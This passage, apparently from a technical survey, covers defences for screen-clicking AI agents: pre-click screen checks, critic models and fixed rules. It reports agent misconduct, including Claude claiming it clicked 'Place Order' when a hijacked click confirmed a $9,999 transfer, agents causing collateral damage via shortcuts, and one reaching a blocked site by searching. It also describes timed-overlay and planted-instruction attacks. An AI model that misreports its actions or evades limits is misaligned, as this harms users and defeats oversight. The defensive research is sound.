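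The harness can also ask for several predictions and see whether they agree. Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, drew ten predictions for each instruction and grouped nearby points into regions. One of their three measures of uncertainty compares the scores $S_1$ and $S_2$ of the two strongest regions. Leaving out a small constant, it is

$$U = 1 - \frac{S_1 - S_2}{S_1}.$$

If the points divide evenly between two identical exit buttons, $U$ is 1. If nine of ten points fall on one button and the tenth on the other, and the regions are the same size, $U$ is about 0.11. The harness carries out the click if the combined uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise, it refers the click to a stronger model or stops.

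To set the threshold, the operator needs test clicks with known answers. The method chooses the highest threshold that, with a given confidence, keeps the share of wrong clicks among those it accepts below a limit. In one experiment, a small model that passed its uncertain cases to Gemini got 58.66 per cent right on ScreenSpot-Pro, about 5 points more than Gemini alone. But the limit in that experiment was 34 per cent, so about a third of the accepted clicks could have been wrong, which is far too many for a payment page.

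A stricter limit requires a better model and more test clicks. An operator needs about 300 accepted test clicks with no errors to be 95 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of accepted clicks are wrong, since $0.99^{298} \approx 0.05$. The guarantee holds only for screens like those in the test.

Comparing repeated predictions can show when a model is uncertain, but it misses errors that the model makes consistently. Ten predictions with the same scaling error will agree closely, as will ten from a model that consistently misreads an icon. Altering the screenshot between predictions makes such errors less likely to repeat. In *PointerBench*, a method that combines predictions from several altered views scored highest among the specialist models, but its average was only 59.3 per cent.

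### When only pixels exist

On a remote desktop, the harness has no list of elements, but it can run text recognition around the proposed click point and compare the nearest words with the stated intent. *Tactile* (2026) does something similar when choosing its targets. It combines accessibility elements, recognised lines of text and visual regions into one list of candidates, and if it has only a line of text, it clicks the centre of that line.

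This check works reasonably well for a button with "Save" written on it. It can't identify an unlabelled icon, detect an invisible layer, or distinguish two buttons with the same words. In those cases the harness can only make a second visual judgement. In many programs it can get a little more evidence by moving the pointer over the target without clicking, because the control then lights up or displays its name. A keyboard shortcut avoids pointing, but it goes to whichever window has focus.

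*Tactile* also records the evidence behind each target. A reviewer can use such a record to find the clicks that were based on pixels alone and examine those first.

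## Checking that the screen has not changed before the click

A look-up at (648, 108) shows what is there when the harness runs it, but the agent's model chose the point from an older screenshot. While the model reasons, pages keep loading, advertisements rotate, and notifications appear and disappear. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured an average delay of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and action, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds, on ten OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.6.

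Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The term comes from operating systems, where a program may check that a file is safe and then open it by name, while an attacker puts a different file under that name in between. For an agent, the check is the model's reading of the screenshot and the use is the click. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give a formal condition. Let $s_c$ be the state of the page when the agent looks and $s_u$ its state when action $a$ arrives, and let $\text{Bind}(a, s)$ be the element or value that the action refers to in state $s$. The action goes wrong when

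$$s_c \neq s_u \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \text{Bind}(a, s_u).$$

A ticking clock changes the screen without affecting what the agent clicks. If an advertisement loads late and covers the "Continue" button, the click opens the advertiser's page instead. The difficult part of designing a useful check is telling these cases apart.

### Missed, stale, invalidated and late actions

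*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) divides a response into four events: the environment changes (E), an observation reaches the agent (O), the decision becomes final (D), and the application receives the action (A). An action can fail in four ways, each with its own remedy, and the length of the delay doesn't show which failure occurred.

| Failure | What happens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
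| Missed | The evidence disappears before the agent observes it | Keep observing while the model reasons |
| Stale | A newer observation arrives before D, but the agent uses an older one | Compare the pending action with the newest observation |
| Invalidated | The action is right at D, but the screen changes before A | Shorten the time from D to A |
| Late | The action arrives after the opportunity has closed | Respond faster |

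If a harness can still cancel a click after the model has answered, D moves to the moment of dispatch. The harness then has a chance to catch stale actions, and a correct action has much less time to become invalid. This does not help with late actions.

Chen and Wang tested agents on five small tasks, such as clicking a notification before it disappears. In the Live condition, the task kept running while the agent reasoned. In the Replay condition, the agent received the same changing screenshots at the same times, but an action that was right for the first screenshot still counted as correct. One agent succeeded in 96 per cent of trials in Replay and 29 per cent in Live, so the changing screenshots alone caused few of its failures.

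Slow responses explain only some of the failures. Qwen3.8-27B took 5.3 seconds to click a notification that disappeared after four seconds. It also missed a drifting balloon every time, even though its clicks arrived before the deadline. When Chen and Wang took the click position from the latest screenshot, but left the model's response and timing unchanged, success rose from 0 to 100 per cent.

They also compared this with asking the model again. The table gives successes in 100 trials with the same model.

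| Change on the screen | Keep the action | Ask the model again | Update the position or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps 96 pixels once | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Asking the model again added up to 6.1 seconds, and the balloon kept drifting. A harness that restarts the model after every change can make things worse on a screen that never settles. Updating the click position took about a millisecond, but the researchers had to write a separate update rule for each task. Updating also assumes that the decision is still right. In another task, a trading signal switches from buy to sell while the model is reasoning, and an updated position for the "Buy" button only helps the agent make the wrong trade. If a price changes before a purchase,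 the model has to decide again.

### Changes that an attacker times

Someone who controls a web page can schedule a change for the seconds when the model is reasoning. Unlike a planted instruction, this requires no deception of the model, which reads a genuine page correctly. Jiang and colleagues tested three kinds of change:

- *Layout:* a subscription pop-up appears over the link to an article.
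- *Data:* the user allows at most $600 for a ticket, and the price rises from $500 to $700 after the agent has decided to buy. The purchase button stays where it was.
- *Expiring state:* a one-time password expires before the agent submits it.

One study tested ten open-source agents on nine pages built for the test and five real websites. Seven agents failed in all 14 cases. The other three avoided the layout failures because they click elements by reference, not by coordinates. They still failed every case of the other two kinds, since a reference to the purchase button doesn't show whether the price beside it has changed. Some cases are strict. Two ask for a live stock or Bitcoin price and count an outdated answer as a failure, a mistake a person could easily make. The results show that these agents don't check the screen again before acting, but not how often a real site would exploit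 this.

The attacker in Xu's desktop study has much more access, because their program is already running in the user's session. Such a program could do a lot of damage without the agent's help, so the study is more useful for showing how completely an agent can overlook a change. The program alters the screen one second after the screenshot. The table gives the share of trials in which it captured the agent's click.

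| Change | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A window covers the whole screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| A hidden window rises over "Place Order" | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| A transparent layer in the web page catches the click | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

The zero for Qwen3.6-plus is luck, because Xu had positioned the window for Claude's clicks and Qwen's landed 5 to 20 pixels below it. Claude reported that it had clicked "Place Order" when its click had gone to a window offering to confirm a transfer of $9,999, so a reviewer who read only the agent's account would find nothing wrong. Smaller overlays, such as a banner in the corner, didn't capture any clicks.

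### One more look before dispatch

Xu's defence runs in the harness after the model has chosen a click:

1. It takes a fresh screenshot.
2. It cuts out a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click point from the old and new screenshots and compares them. The measure, structural similarity, equals 1 for identical images, and the harness cancels the click if the result is below 0.92.
3. It compares the rest of the screen and cancels the click if more than 0.2 per cent of the pixels have changed noticeably in brightness.
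4. It compares the list of open windows with the earlier list and cancels the click if there is a new window with a word such as "security" or "alert" in its title.
5. If nothing has triggered a stop, it sends the click.

With Claude as the agent, this check stopped all 180 attacks that used overlays or rising windows, and it added less than 0.1 seconds per action. There were no false alarms in 30 runs without an attack, but with so small a sample, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 9.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, 95 per cent of runs with 30 clicks would have at least one needless stop.

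The window list caught nothing that the image comparisons had missed. The hidden window was already on the list when the agent looked, so it didn't count as new. *Hybrid Computer Use* describes a stricter comparison of the visible windows, their stacking order and which one is active. This should detect when a hidden window comes to the front, but not changes inside a window. It also seems to interrupt ordinary work very little. In tests with GPT-5.4 on OSWorld, 88 of 10,783 desktop calls failed because something they relied on was out of date.

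Xu's check stopped only one of 45 attacks with the transparent layer, and it did so because of an unrelated browser animation. The layer changes no pixels, so no comparison of screenshots can find it. On a web page, the harness can repeat the look-up from the previous section just before the click. This would show the layer in front of the button.

The check can also miss a changed price. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the limit of 0.2 per cent is about 4,100 pixels, and a few digits in normal type change far fewer, so the click goes ahead unless the price is close to the button. An advertisement of 300 by 250 pixels that changes its picture can alter up to 75,000 pixels, or 3.6 per cent of the screen, and stop a harmless click.

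In a browser, the page's structure gives better evidence about text. The defence by Jiang and colleagues has the browser record changes from the moment the agent looks, including new or removed elements, altered text and changes in size. Just before the action, the harness reads the record and, if it shows any change, cancels the action and alerts the user. This added less than 0.05 seconds per step. Over ten runs of each case, OpenAI's sample agent failed in all 14 cases without the defence and in none with it. A system-prompt warning about page changes made no measurable difference. These results count a cancelled action as a success for the defence, whether or not the agent went on to finish the task.

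About 0.13 seconds still pass between this check and the action. To use them, an attacker has to guess when the model will finish reasoning. If it is equally likely to finish at any moment within a range of five seconds, the attacker's best chance per attempt is

$$\frac{0.13}{5} \approx 2.6\%.$$

The researchers' attacks succeeded in two of 1,000 trials with a fixed delay and three of 1,000 with a random one. To close the gap completely, the browser would have to check the page and click in a single operation, which current browsers don't offer. The record also doesn't show when a price has changed on the server but not yet on the page.

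The final screen check has to come after every slower check. Xu estimates that asking a second model would take about five seconds, nearly as long as the original gap between the screenshot and the click. A person may take a minute to approve a payment, so the harness should compare the screen again after the approval.

### Harmless changes

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests Xu's check on tasks without an attacker. On 100 OSWorld tasks, the check lowered the share of steps with a stale action from 17.4 to 12.2 per cent, while the success rate hardly changed. On 49 tasks with web pages that change by themselves, the success rate fell from 39.5 to 33.3 per cent with one model and from 34.7 to 32.0 per cent with a smaller one. Results varied by several points between runs, so the smaller drop may be chance. But most of the losses were on live dashboards and short-lived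 notifications, where a pixel comparison can't distinguish a routine refresh from a change that matters. Each needless stop also makes the agent reason again for several seconds while the page keeps changing.

Their alternative, NightWatch, uses a small model that watches the screen continuously and answers fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the target is still in place. Simple rules then act on the answers:

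- If a dialog, an error or a different page appears while the agent's model is reasoning, the harness interrupts it and starts again from the current screen.
- If the target has gone, changed or disappeared behind something, the harness cancels the click.
- After an action, the harness takes the next screenshot as soon as the page has settled, where other harnesses wait for a fixed time.

Success rose to 44.2 per cent on the changing web pages. When Su and colleagues removed the rule that cancels clicks, the share of actions whose target had changed before dispatch rose from 3.6 to 15.9 per cent. The check before dispatch took about 0.25 seconds.

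On OSWorld, NightWatch halved the share of stale actions to 8.3 per cent but cancelled only about three actions per 100 tasks, so most of the improvement must have come from better-timed screenshots. For an agent that works mainly in ordinary office programs, waiting for a page to finish loading may therefore prevent more errors than cancelling clicks.

NightWatch cancels at most two actions per step so that the agent doesn't get stuck. This limit is reasonable for navigation, but before a commit action, a third warning should stop the run. The evaluation did not include attackers, and because NightWatch works from pixels, it can't detect a transparent layer.

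### Several actions from one screenshot

All of these checks compare the current screen with the screenshot the model used to choose its action. This works for a single click, but the model may return several actions at once. OpenAI's older preview tool returned one action per call, while the current tool returns a list. According to the guide, developers should run every action in order before taking the next screenshot.

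Suppose a model sees a screenshot with a closed "Country" menu and plans three clicks: open the menu, select its third entry and click "Submit". If the menu loads slowly, the second click lands on whatever is where the entry should have appeared, and the third submits the form with the wrong country.

Comparing the screen with the original screenshot before each click doesn't solve this, because the open menu is a change and the harness would stop even when everything had gone to plan. The harness could instead compare the screen with a screenshot taken right after the previous action. That would show whether anything had moved since then, but not whether the menu had opened as planned, because the harness has no picture of the expected screen.

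The model can state part of that expectation in words. In *Hybrid Computer Use*, a batch can contain up to 64 actions. Where an application provides accessibility data, the model can add a step between actions that waits for a change, such as a dialog opening. If the dialog doesn't open in time, the rest of the batch doesn't run. For clicks at coordinates, the harness checks the window layout before each click. If the layout has changed, the harness blocks that click and all later ones and returns a fresh screenshot. But a menu drawn inside a web page doesn't change the window layout, so this check wouldn't help with the "Country" example.

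Models differ in how often they send several actions in one call. In the same study, 58 per cent of Claude Opus 5.5's calls that acted on the desktop contained two or more actions, compared with 11 to 21 per cent for three other models. The model analysed in *CUA-Gym* (2026) sent 90.6 per cent of its left clicks and 98 per cent of its right clicks alone, probably because it needed to see the result. It always sent scrolls and drags with other actions, as parts of a longer gesture. This division is sensible, but about one left click in ten still shared a screenshot with other actions.

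An operator can allow batches of navigation actions and end each batch before any action that commits a change. The operator's own code runs the batch, so it can stop before "Submit", take a new screenshot and have the model decide again. The code has to check for key presses as well as clicks, because Enter can also submit the form.

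## Judging a proposed action before it runs

A click can land on the button the agent chose, on a screen that hasn't changed, and still do something the user didn't want. To catch this, the harness can use a critic, a second model that judges the action before it runs. The critic receives the user's instruction, some record of the run so far, the current screenshot and the proposed action. *Look Before You Leap* (Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such critic, GUI-Critic-R1, and gives deletions and payments as examples of mistakes that may be irreversible.

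### What counts as a misaligned action

A critic needs a standard to judge by. A list of forbidden actions will never cover everything an agent might wrongly do, so Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, start from what the user wants. They call an action aligned if it meets three conditions:

1. It serves the user's instruction, and not some other instruction, such as one planted on a web page.
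2. It has no unauthorised or unwanted consequences.
3. It can reasonably count as a contribution to the task, whether direct or indirect.

An action that fails any of the three is misaligned. The agent may be following a malicious instruction, causing harm by mistake, or doing something irrelevant, such as opening an unrelated program.

Under the definition, an action can be aligned without being the best one. Looking for a setting in the wrong menu is aligned because it is a genuine attempt at the task, and a critic that objected to every detour would block a lot of ordinary work. The second condition is the hardest to apply because users rarely say in the instruction which consequences they would object to. The people who labelled actions for the study disagreed mainly about how serious a harm was.

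Those labels make up MisActBench, a set of 2,264 steps from 558 runs. Of these, 1,000 are misaligned: 562 follow malicious instructions, 210 do harm by mistake and 228 are irrelevant. Three people labelled each step, and their agreement was 0.84, where 1 is perfect.

The steps with malicious instructions come from runs in which an attack succeeded. Harmful mistakes are rare in normal runs, so the team created more. A model picked a plausible mistake from 13 types, such as deleting a file or changing its permissions, and the team inserted the necessary actions into a normal run and replayed it. In one example, the user wants a video's subtitles saved in a separate file. The agent saves them, then deletes the original video as if cleaning up. These constructed cases were only slightly easier to detect than natural ones. The annotators had also removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or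 clicking on empty space, so the benchmark has fewer of these than a real log.

### How DeAction judges a step

Ning and colleagues also built a critic, DeAction. It needs only the agent's actions and screenshots, so it works with closed models too. Each proposed action goes through up to three stages:

1. *Fast check.* A model decides whether the action is plainly a normal part of the task, such as opening the email program when the user wants to send an email. It may give only one sentence of reasoning, which saves time. If the answer is yes, the harness carries out the action.
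2. *Full analysis.* For any other action, a model looks for planted instructions in the screenshot, works out what the action does, predicts the result and compares that result with the user's objective.
3. *Feedback.* If the verdict is "misaligned", the harness holds the action back and sends the analysis to the agent, which proposes a different action. The new action goes through the same stages. In the live tests, the agent could make up to three corrections.

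The critic gets a short written summary of each earlier step instead of the old screenshots. A model writes each summary by comparing the screens before and after the action, while the agent keeps working. Summaries average 41 tokens, compared with more than 1,000 for a screenshot. The critic was also more accurate with summaries than with screenshots, and its time per step fell from 18 seconds to 11.

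A summary of earlier steps can omit a detail the critic needs later. In the purchase-order task from *OSWorld 2.0*, a chat message changes the approved vendor. If the summary records only that the agent opened the chat, the critic cannot detect, many steps later, that the order names the wrong company.

With GPT-5.1 Thinking as its model, DeAction had a precision of 89.9 per cent on MisActBench, so about nine in ten of its flags were correct. Its recall was 76.8 per cent, so it missed nearly a quarter of the misaligned steps. Two older methods, adapted to work with screenshots, had a precision of only 56 and 61 per cent with the same model. In a separate breakdown by type, DeAction caught 90 per cent of the steps that followed malicious instructions, 74 per cent of the harmful mistakes and 68 per cent of the irrelevant actions. The first type may be easier to catch because planted instructions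 are often visible on the screen, while an agent's own mistakes leave no such evidence.

Ning and colleagues then ran DeAction live with three agents. For the attacks, they used 50 high-risk tasks from RedTeamCUA, the test bed that plants text in forums, chats and shared files. Each cell shows the result without DeAction, then with it.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed despite the attack | Ordinary OSWorld tasks completed |
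|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% → 6% | 44% → 76% | 42.9% → 40.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use model | 42% → 4% | 82% → 84% | 26.0% → 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32% → 2% | 48% → 60% | 39.0% → 39.6% |

A warning in the system prompt had a much smaller effect, lowering the rate for OpenCUA-72B only from 32 to 24 per cent. However, the attack texts come from an existing benchmark, and nobody rewrote them to get past DeAction. An attacker who could practise against it would probably do better, as attackers did against the screenshot detectors. The changes on ordinary tasks are small and come from comparing new runs with public leaderboard scores, so some may be due to chance.

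DeAction added 7.2 seconds to each step, about a quarter of the 28.1-second total. This would add 38 minutes to an *OSWorld 2.0* workflow of 318 tool calls, the average for Claude Opus 4.7. The model calls cost about 1.1 cents per step when they all used GPT-5.1 Thinking. Using a smaller model for the fast check and the summaries cut this to 0.4 cents, with about the same accuracy. Using a smaller model for the full analysis gave noticeably worse results.

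### Why most flags are false when mistakes are rare

In MisActBench, 44 per cent of the steps are misaligned. A real agent takes misaligned steps much less often, so a much smaller share of flags will be correct in real use than on the benchmark, as with Operator's monitor.

The benchmark figures first have to be turned into a false alarm rate. DeAction caught 768 of the 1,000 misaligned steps, and these made up 89.9 per cent of its flags. It must therefore have raised about $768 / 0.899 \approx 854$ flags, of which 86 were on good steps. There were 1,264 good steps, so the false alarm rate is

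$$f = \frac{86}{1264} \approx 6.8\%.$$

If $m$ is the share of steps that are misaligned and $r$ the recall, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{r\,m}{r\,m + f\,(1-m)}.$$

If 1 step in 100 is misaligned and DeAction is as accurate as it was on the benchmark, then in 1,000 steps it would flag about 8 of the 10 misaligned ones and about 68 of the 990 aligned ones. Only about one flag in ten would be correct.

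The live tests used a cheaper model, GPT-5.1 Instant, whose benchmark figures imply a false alarm rate of about 25 per cent. On ordinary OSWorld tasks, with no attacker, the model flagged 15.9 per cent of steps. If even half of those flags were correct, at least one step in 13 would have been misaligned.

Despite so many flags, the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, because a flag gave the agent feedback instead of ending the run. If the harness stopped at every flag, false alarms would end most long runs. With feedback, a false alarm usually adds only one more proposal and a few seconds, and the agent may find another route to the same result, such as a keyboard shortcut in place of a menu. Across all the live tests, 78 per cent of the flagged steps ended with an action that DeAction approved, most of them after a single revision. Because this figure relies on the critic's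 own verdict, it doesn't show how many of the revised actions were right.

Feedback also gives a bad action more than one chance. With three corrections, an agent can make four proposals for the same step. If all four were misaligned and the critic caught each with a probability of 0.768, independently of the others, the chance that at least one got through would be

$$1 - 0.768^4 \approx 65\%.$$

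The low attack success rates suggest that agents usually drop a planted instruction once the critic points it out. An agent that has misunderstood the task may be more persistent. An approval for a payment or deletion deserves less trust if it follows two or three rejections than if it comes on the first attempt. The harness should log the rejected proposals.

The operator also has to decide what happens when an action is still flagged after the last allowed revision. In the live tests, about 3.6 per cent of all steps were still flagged after two revisions. Letting the agent proceed may be acceptable if the action only opens a menu, but the critic then can't stop any action that the agent keeps proposing.

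### Marking the click on the screenshot

Critics, like human reviewers, have trouble judging an action such as "click at (648, 108)". The agent usually sends a description with the coordinates, and the description is much easier to judge. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent writes that it will click on the Sales menu, the right next step, but its coordinates point to the Catalog icon beside it. GUI-Critic-R1 accepted the description and approved the click.

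A critic can also misread a correct click. In a presentation program, an agent clicked at (339, 76) to open the "Slide" menu. DeAction misidentified this as the "Window" menu and flagged the click as unrelated to the task.

Lee and colleagues designed their system, HiViG, to make the critic look at the target. The harness draws a red X on a copy of the screenshot at the proposed coordinates. The critic then works through a fixed sequence:

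1. It names the text or icon directly under the centre of the X, and then whatever is next to it.
2. It compares this with the agent's description of the click.
3. It predicts how the screen will change.
4. It decides whether that change helps with the user's task.

If the critic judges the action to be wrong, it picks one of 12 types of error, such as a near miss or a control that doesn't exist, and writes an explanation for the agent. The critic is a fairly small model with 8 billion parameters. Its training included 32,000 examples of this task, half of them with a deliberate error. The description was missing from 30 per cent of the examples, so the model had to learn to judge from the picture.

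HiViG also keeps a running summary of what the agent has achieved, and the agent reads it before choosing its next action. The table shows the share of tasks that each of two agents completed on three benchmarks.

| Agent | Tasks | No critic | GUI-Critic-R1 | HiViG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Web | 13.0% | 13.6% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Phone | 44.2% | 49.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Windows desktop | 35.7% | 34.4% | 38.0% |
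| Gemini 3 Flash | Web | 30.5% | 22.1% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Phone | 58.0% | 53.6% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Windows desktop | 35.8% | 32.5% | 44.2% |

HiViG improved every result, but its click check contributed less to the gain than its running summary. On the web tasks, Gemini 3 Flash reached 42.9 per cent with the summary alone and 35.1 per cent with the click check alone. Many of the model's failures came from losing track of what it had already tried.

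Marking the proposed click point with an X on the screenshot helps the critic. When Lee and colleagues trained the critic without the mark, Qwen3-VL-32B's success rate on the web tasks fell from 25.3 to 20.8 per cent. A harness can easily draw the X for any critic that receives screenshots, though a critic without this training may benefit less. On a web page, the harness can also give the critic the name of the control under the point, which it already has from the look-up before the click. The full HiViG system raised the time per step from 8.2 to 17.4 seconds.

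HiViG's critic still misses fine visual differences. When the user asked for a red circle in a drawing program and the agent chose dark red, the critic didn't flag the mistake. In a phone's clock app, an action hid an alarm's details but left the alarm in place, and the running summary recorded the alarm as deleted. The second error is worse for a supervisor because the agent then plans from a false record.

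### When a critic makes a good agent worse

The table also shows that Gemini 3 Flash did worse with GUI-Critic-R1 than with no critic on all three kinds of task. On the web tasks, it succeeded more than a quarter less often.

GUI-Critic-R1 learned from about 11,000 examples, all from phones. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Oracle*, attributed its weakness on other platforms partly to this and trained a critic on about 310,000 examples from phones, websites and desktops. Recordings of expert users contain few mistakes, so they made wrong actions by altering correct ones in four ways:

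- The agent overlooks a small change on the screen, for example by typing before it has clicked on the text field.
- It reaches an unexpected page and carries on without going back.
- It stops too early, or continues after the task is finished.
- It clicks on the wrong control.

One test of critics used 738 actions that a small agent had proposed and human experts had labelled right or wrong. About half were wrong, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. GPT-5 judged 68.2 per cent correctly, OS-Oracle 68.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 66.9 and GUI-Critic-R1 59.5. DeAction scored higher on MisActBench, at 85.9 per cent, but the two tests measure different things. A clumsy action can be aligned in Ning and colleagues' sense and still not advance the task, and it is often hard to tell from one screenshot whether a step will be useful.

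HiViG's critic judged 59.3 per cent of the same actions correctly. Lee and colleagues emphasise that it rejected only 1.9 per cent of the correct actions, but their published figures together imply that it also rejected fewer than one in five of the wrong ones. The first rate is low partly because the critic rejects few actions of any kind, so an operator who wants to stop bad payments needs to know both rates.

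The conference supplement, *OS-Oracle* (2026), reports tests in which critics guided agents live. The small agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 29.2 per cent of OSWorld tasks alone, 31.0 per cent with OS-Oracle, 28.5 per cent with GPT-4o and 24.2 per cent with GUI-Critic-R1. In one phone example, a calendar event should have started at 17:00, but the agent had set the clock to 18:00 and was about to press "OK". GPT-4o approved the action on the grounds that the agent had selected a time and now needed to confirm it, while OS-Oracle detected that the time was wrong.

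A short calculation shows why a critic can help a weak agent and harm a strong one. Let $p$ be the share of the agent's actions that are right, $r$ the share of wrong actions that the critic rejects, and $f$ the share of right ones that it rejects. After a rejection, the agent tries once more and is right with probability $q$. The critic then changes the share of right actions by

$$(1-p)\,r\,q \;-\; p\,f\,(1-q).$$

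The first term is the gain from mistakes the critic repairs, and the second is the loss from right actions it turns into wrong ones. With a mediocre critic ($r = 0.6$, $f = 0.3$) and $q = 0.7$, accuracy rises by about 11 percentage points for an agent that is right 60 per cent of the time, but falls by about 4 for one that is right 90 per cent of the time. Accuracy falls for the better agent because the critic has few mistakes to repair and many right actions to spoil. As agents improve, a critic therefore needs a lower false alarm rate to avoid reducing accuracy.

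The value of $q$ depends on how well the agent uses criticism. *OS-Oracle* attributes the small gain with UI-TARS to that model's poor instruction following. With the same critic, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a more general model, improved from 5.0 to 11.6 per cent on OSWorld, though it also had far more mistakes to correct.

The harness can also have the agent propose several actions and the critic choose among them. *GAIA* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) drew eight proposals per step and ran the one its critic rated most likely to be correct. On one set of recorded phone tasks, the share of steps UI-TARS-1.5 got right rose from 32.9 to 50.2 per cent after two rounds of critic training. With parallel hardware, the time per step rose only from 1.5 seconds for one proposal to 3.3 for eight.

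The critic answers with a single word, "correct" or "wrong". It judged about 83 per cent of actions correctly, compared with 71 per cent for a version that reasoned first. The reasoning version trained on far fewer examples and by a different method, so this comparison doesn't settle whether critics should reason. A one-word verdict also gives no reasons that the agent could learn from or a human reviewer could read. If the critic rejects all eight proposed actions, the system runs the first one anyway. That is reasonable for raising a benchmark score, but a supervisor would have to change it before relying on the critic to prevent harm.

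### Mistakes that the agent and the critic share

The critic sees the same screen as the agent, so whatever misleads the agent can also mislead the critic. In one of DeAction's failures, the user wanted to download a dataset by following a shared document. An attacker had added a false requirement to the document that ten terminals be open for the download. The agent had already downloaded the file, but it began opening more terminals and repeating the download in each. DeAction examined the document, found nothing suspicious and approved the action because it matched the instructions. The added requirement didn't look like an attack, and only someone who knew how downloads work would have doubted it.

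An agent can also do damage without an attacker. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) took OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete and changed only the surroundings, so that an easy shortcut would do damage. In one task, the user wants to clear their YouTube history, but the browser also contains other history that the agent should keep. A program checks that the agent both finished the task and left everything else intact.

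Without a critic, the agent completed all 45 tasks but did damage in 17 of them. The researchers then added a critic based on Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the four they had tested. It could reject a proposed action and explain why, and a third rejection ended the run. With the critic, the agent still did damage in 15 tasks. The critic made one harmful run safe and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it.

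The critic here came from a different company than the agent, so using another vendor's model isn't enough to avoid shared mistakes. Part of the problem may be missing information, since the critic saw the instruction, the current screen with its accessibility tree, and the proposed action, but not the earlier steps. If the file the agent is about to overwrite isn't visible at that moment, no model could determine from the screen that it matters.

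Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also tested critics on 324 single actions, which people had labelled as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. DeAction with Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 58 per cent of all the actions correctly, but only 21 per cent of the unsafe ones. The same setup got 84 per cent right on MisActBench.

The drop is less alarming than it looks, because MisActBench tests only whether a critic can tell that an action is misaligned. DeAction's precision and recall for each label imply that it labelled most of the other unsafe actions "unrelated", and the harness would have blocked those too. Overall, DeAction approved roughly 50 of the 244 actions it should have blocked. Confusing the two labels still matters if an operator wants to respond mildly to irrelevant actions and strictly to dangerous ones. None of the four critics correctly judged more than 57 per cent of the actions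 from tasks with hidden hazards.

Even so, a critic built on the agent's own model can be useful, because agents don't always use what they know. *SEAM* (2026) studied bookings that conflict with a recorded fact about the person concerned. When agents worked without a reasoning phase, they never mentioned that fact before confirming in 98.8 per cent of the harmful runs. With reasoning, agents often stated the conflict and confirmed anyway. The researchers also copied runs at the final review page and, in one copy, asked the agent whether the action should go ahead as it stood. Agents then recognised harms that they would otherwise have committed. Chen and colleagues found the same gap between what agents recognise when asked and what they do with planted instructions.

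Asking a separate question helps when the agent has the relevant fact but isn't using it. When the fact is missing, the harness has to supply it, for example by giving the critic a list of the files in the folder, or the full text of the user's spending limit alongside the completed order. With the file list, the critic can detect that clicking "Save" will replace an existing report, which isn't clear from the button or the agent's description of its click.

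## Enforcing fixed rules outside the model

A misleading screen can make a critic approve a bad action, but it has no effect on a fixed rule that the harness applies to data from another source, such as the address of a network request or the name of a function.

### Limits that need no reading of the screen

An operator can set many limits before the agent starts.

| Limit | Where to enforce it | What the rule reads |
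|---|---|---|
| Sites | A filter in the browser or on the network | The address of each request |
| Functions and keys | The harness | The name of the function or key |
| Accounts | A separate browser profile | Which accounts are signed in |
| Files | The virtual machine | Which folders the operator has copied in |
| Spending | The bank or card issuer | The amount of each payment |

The harness runs every function the model calls, so the agent can't use a function the harness doesn't implement. When the model calls an unknown function, Google's sample code only prints a warning. But the same code opens any address the model supplies, so an operator who wants a list of permitted sites has to add one.

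That list has to apply to every request, however the agent causes it. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *CELLMATE* that an agent whose "navigate" function was barred from opening Hacker News still reached the site by searching for it on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result.

Limits on which accounts and files an agent can use also cover actions that nobody thought to forbid. If the browser profile isn't signed in to the bank, no click can send money from the account. An agent with a terminal can get around much of this protection, so the operator has to remove the terminal or restrict it separately.

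A list of permitted sites doesn't control who writes on them, and the sample list for Amazon in *CELLMATE* includes Amazon's advertising network.

### From a rule to a click

Rules about what the agent may do on a permitted site are harder to enforce. An operator may want to allow orders of up to $50, but the harness receives "click at (648, 108)". Those coordinates don't show whether the click places an order or for how much, so something has to determine that before the harness can apply the limit.

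Meng and colleagues check the network request that the click causes. An order leaves the browser as a request to a particular checkout address, whether the agent clicked a button or pressed Enter. The site's developers publish a map that gives such requests names, in this case "PlaceOrder", and a browser extension applies the rule before the request goes out:

$$\text{allow PlaceOrder} \iff \text{total} \le 50 \ \text{ and } \ n < 1.$$

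Here $n$ is the number of orders the agent has already placed. Without it, the agent could place two orders of $49 each. The rule needs four pieces of data:

| Data | Source |
|---|---|
| Which request is an order | The site's map |
| The limit, $50 | The user's request, as read by a model and confirmed by the user |
| The order total | The checkout page's DOM |
| The number of earlier orders | A counter in the extension |

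The total is the weakest of these. The request doesn't contain it, so the extension has to copy it from the page and keep it after the page closes. If the agent raises the quantity and immediately orders, the copy may be out of date, so a small program between the agent and the browser slows down rapid changes. The sample rule also finds the total by its position, the fourth line of a table. If Amazon added a line for vouchers, the rule could read the wrong number. Meng and colleagues recommend that developers give the total a permanent label.

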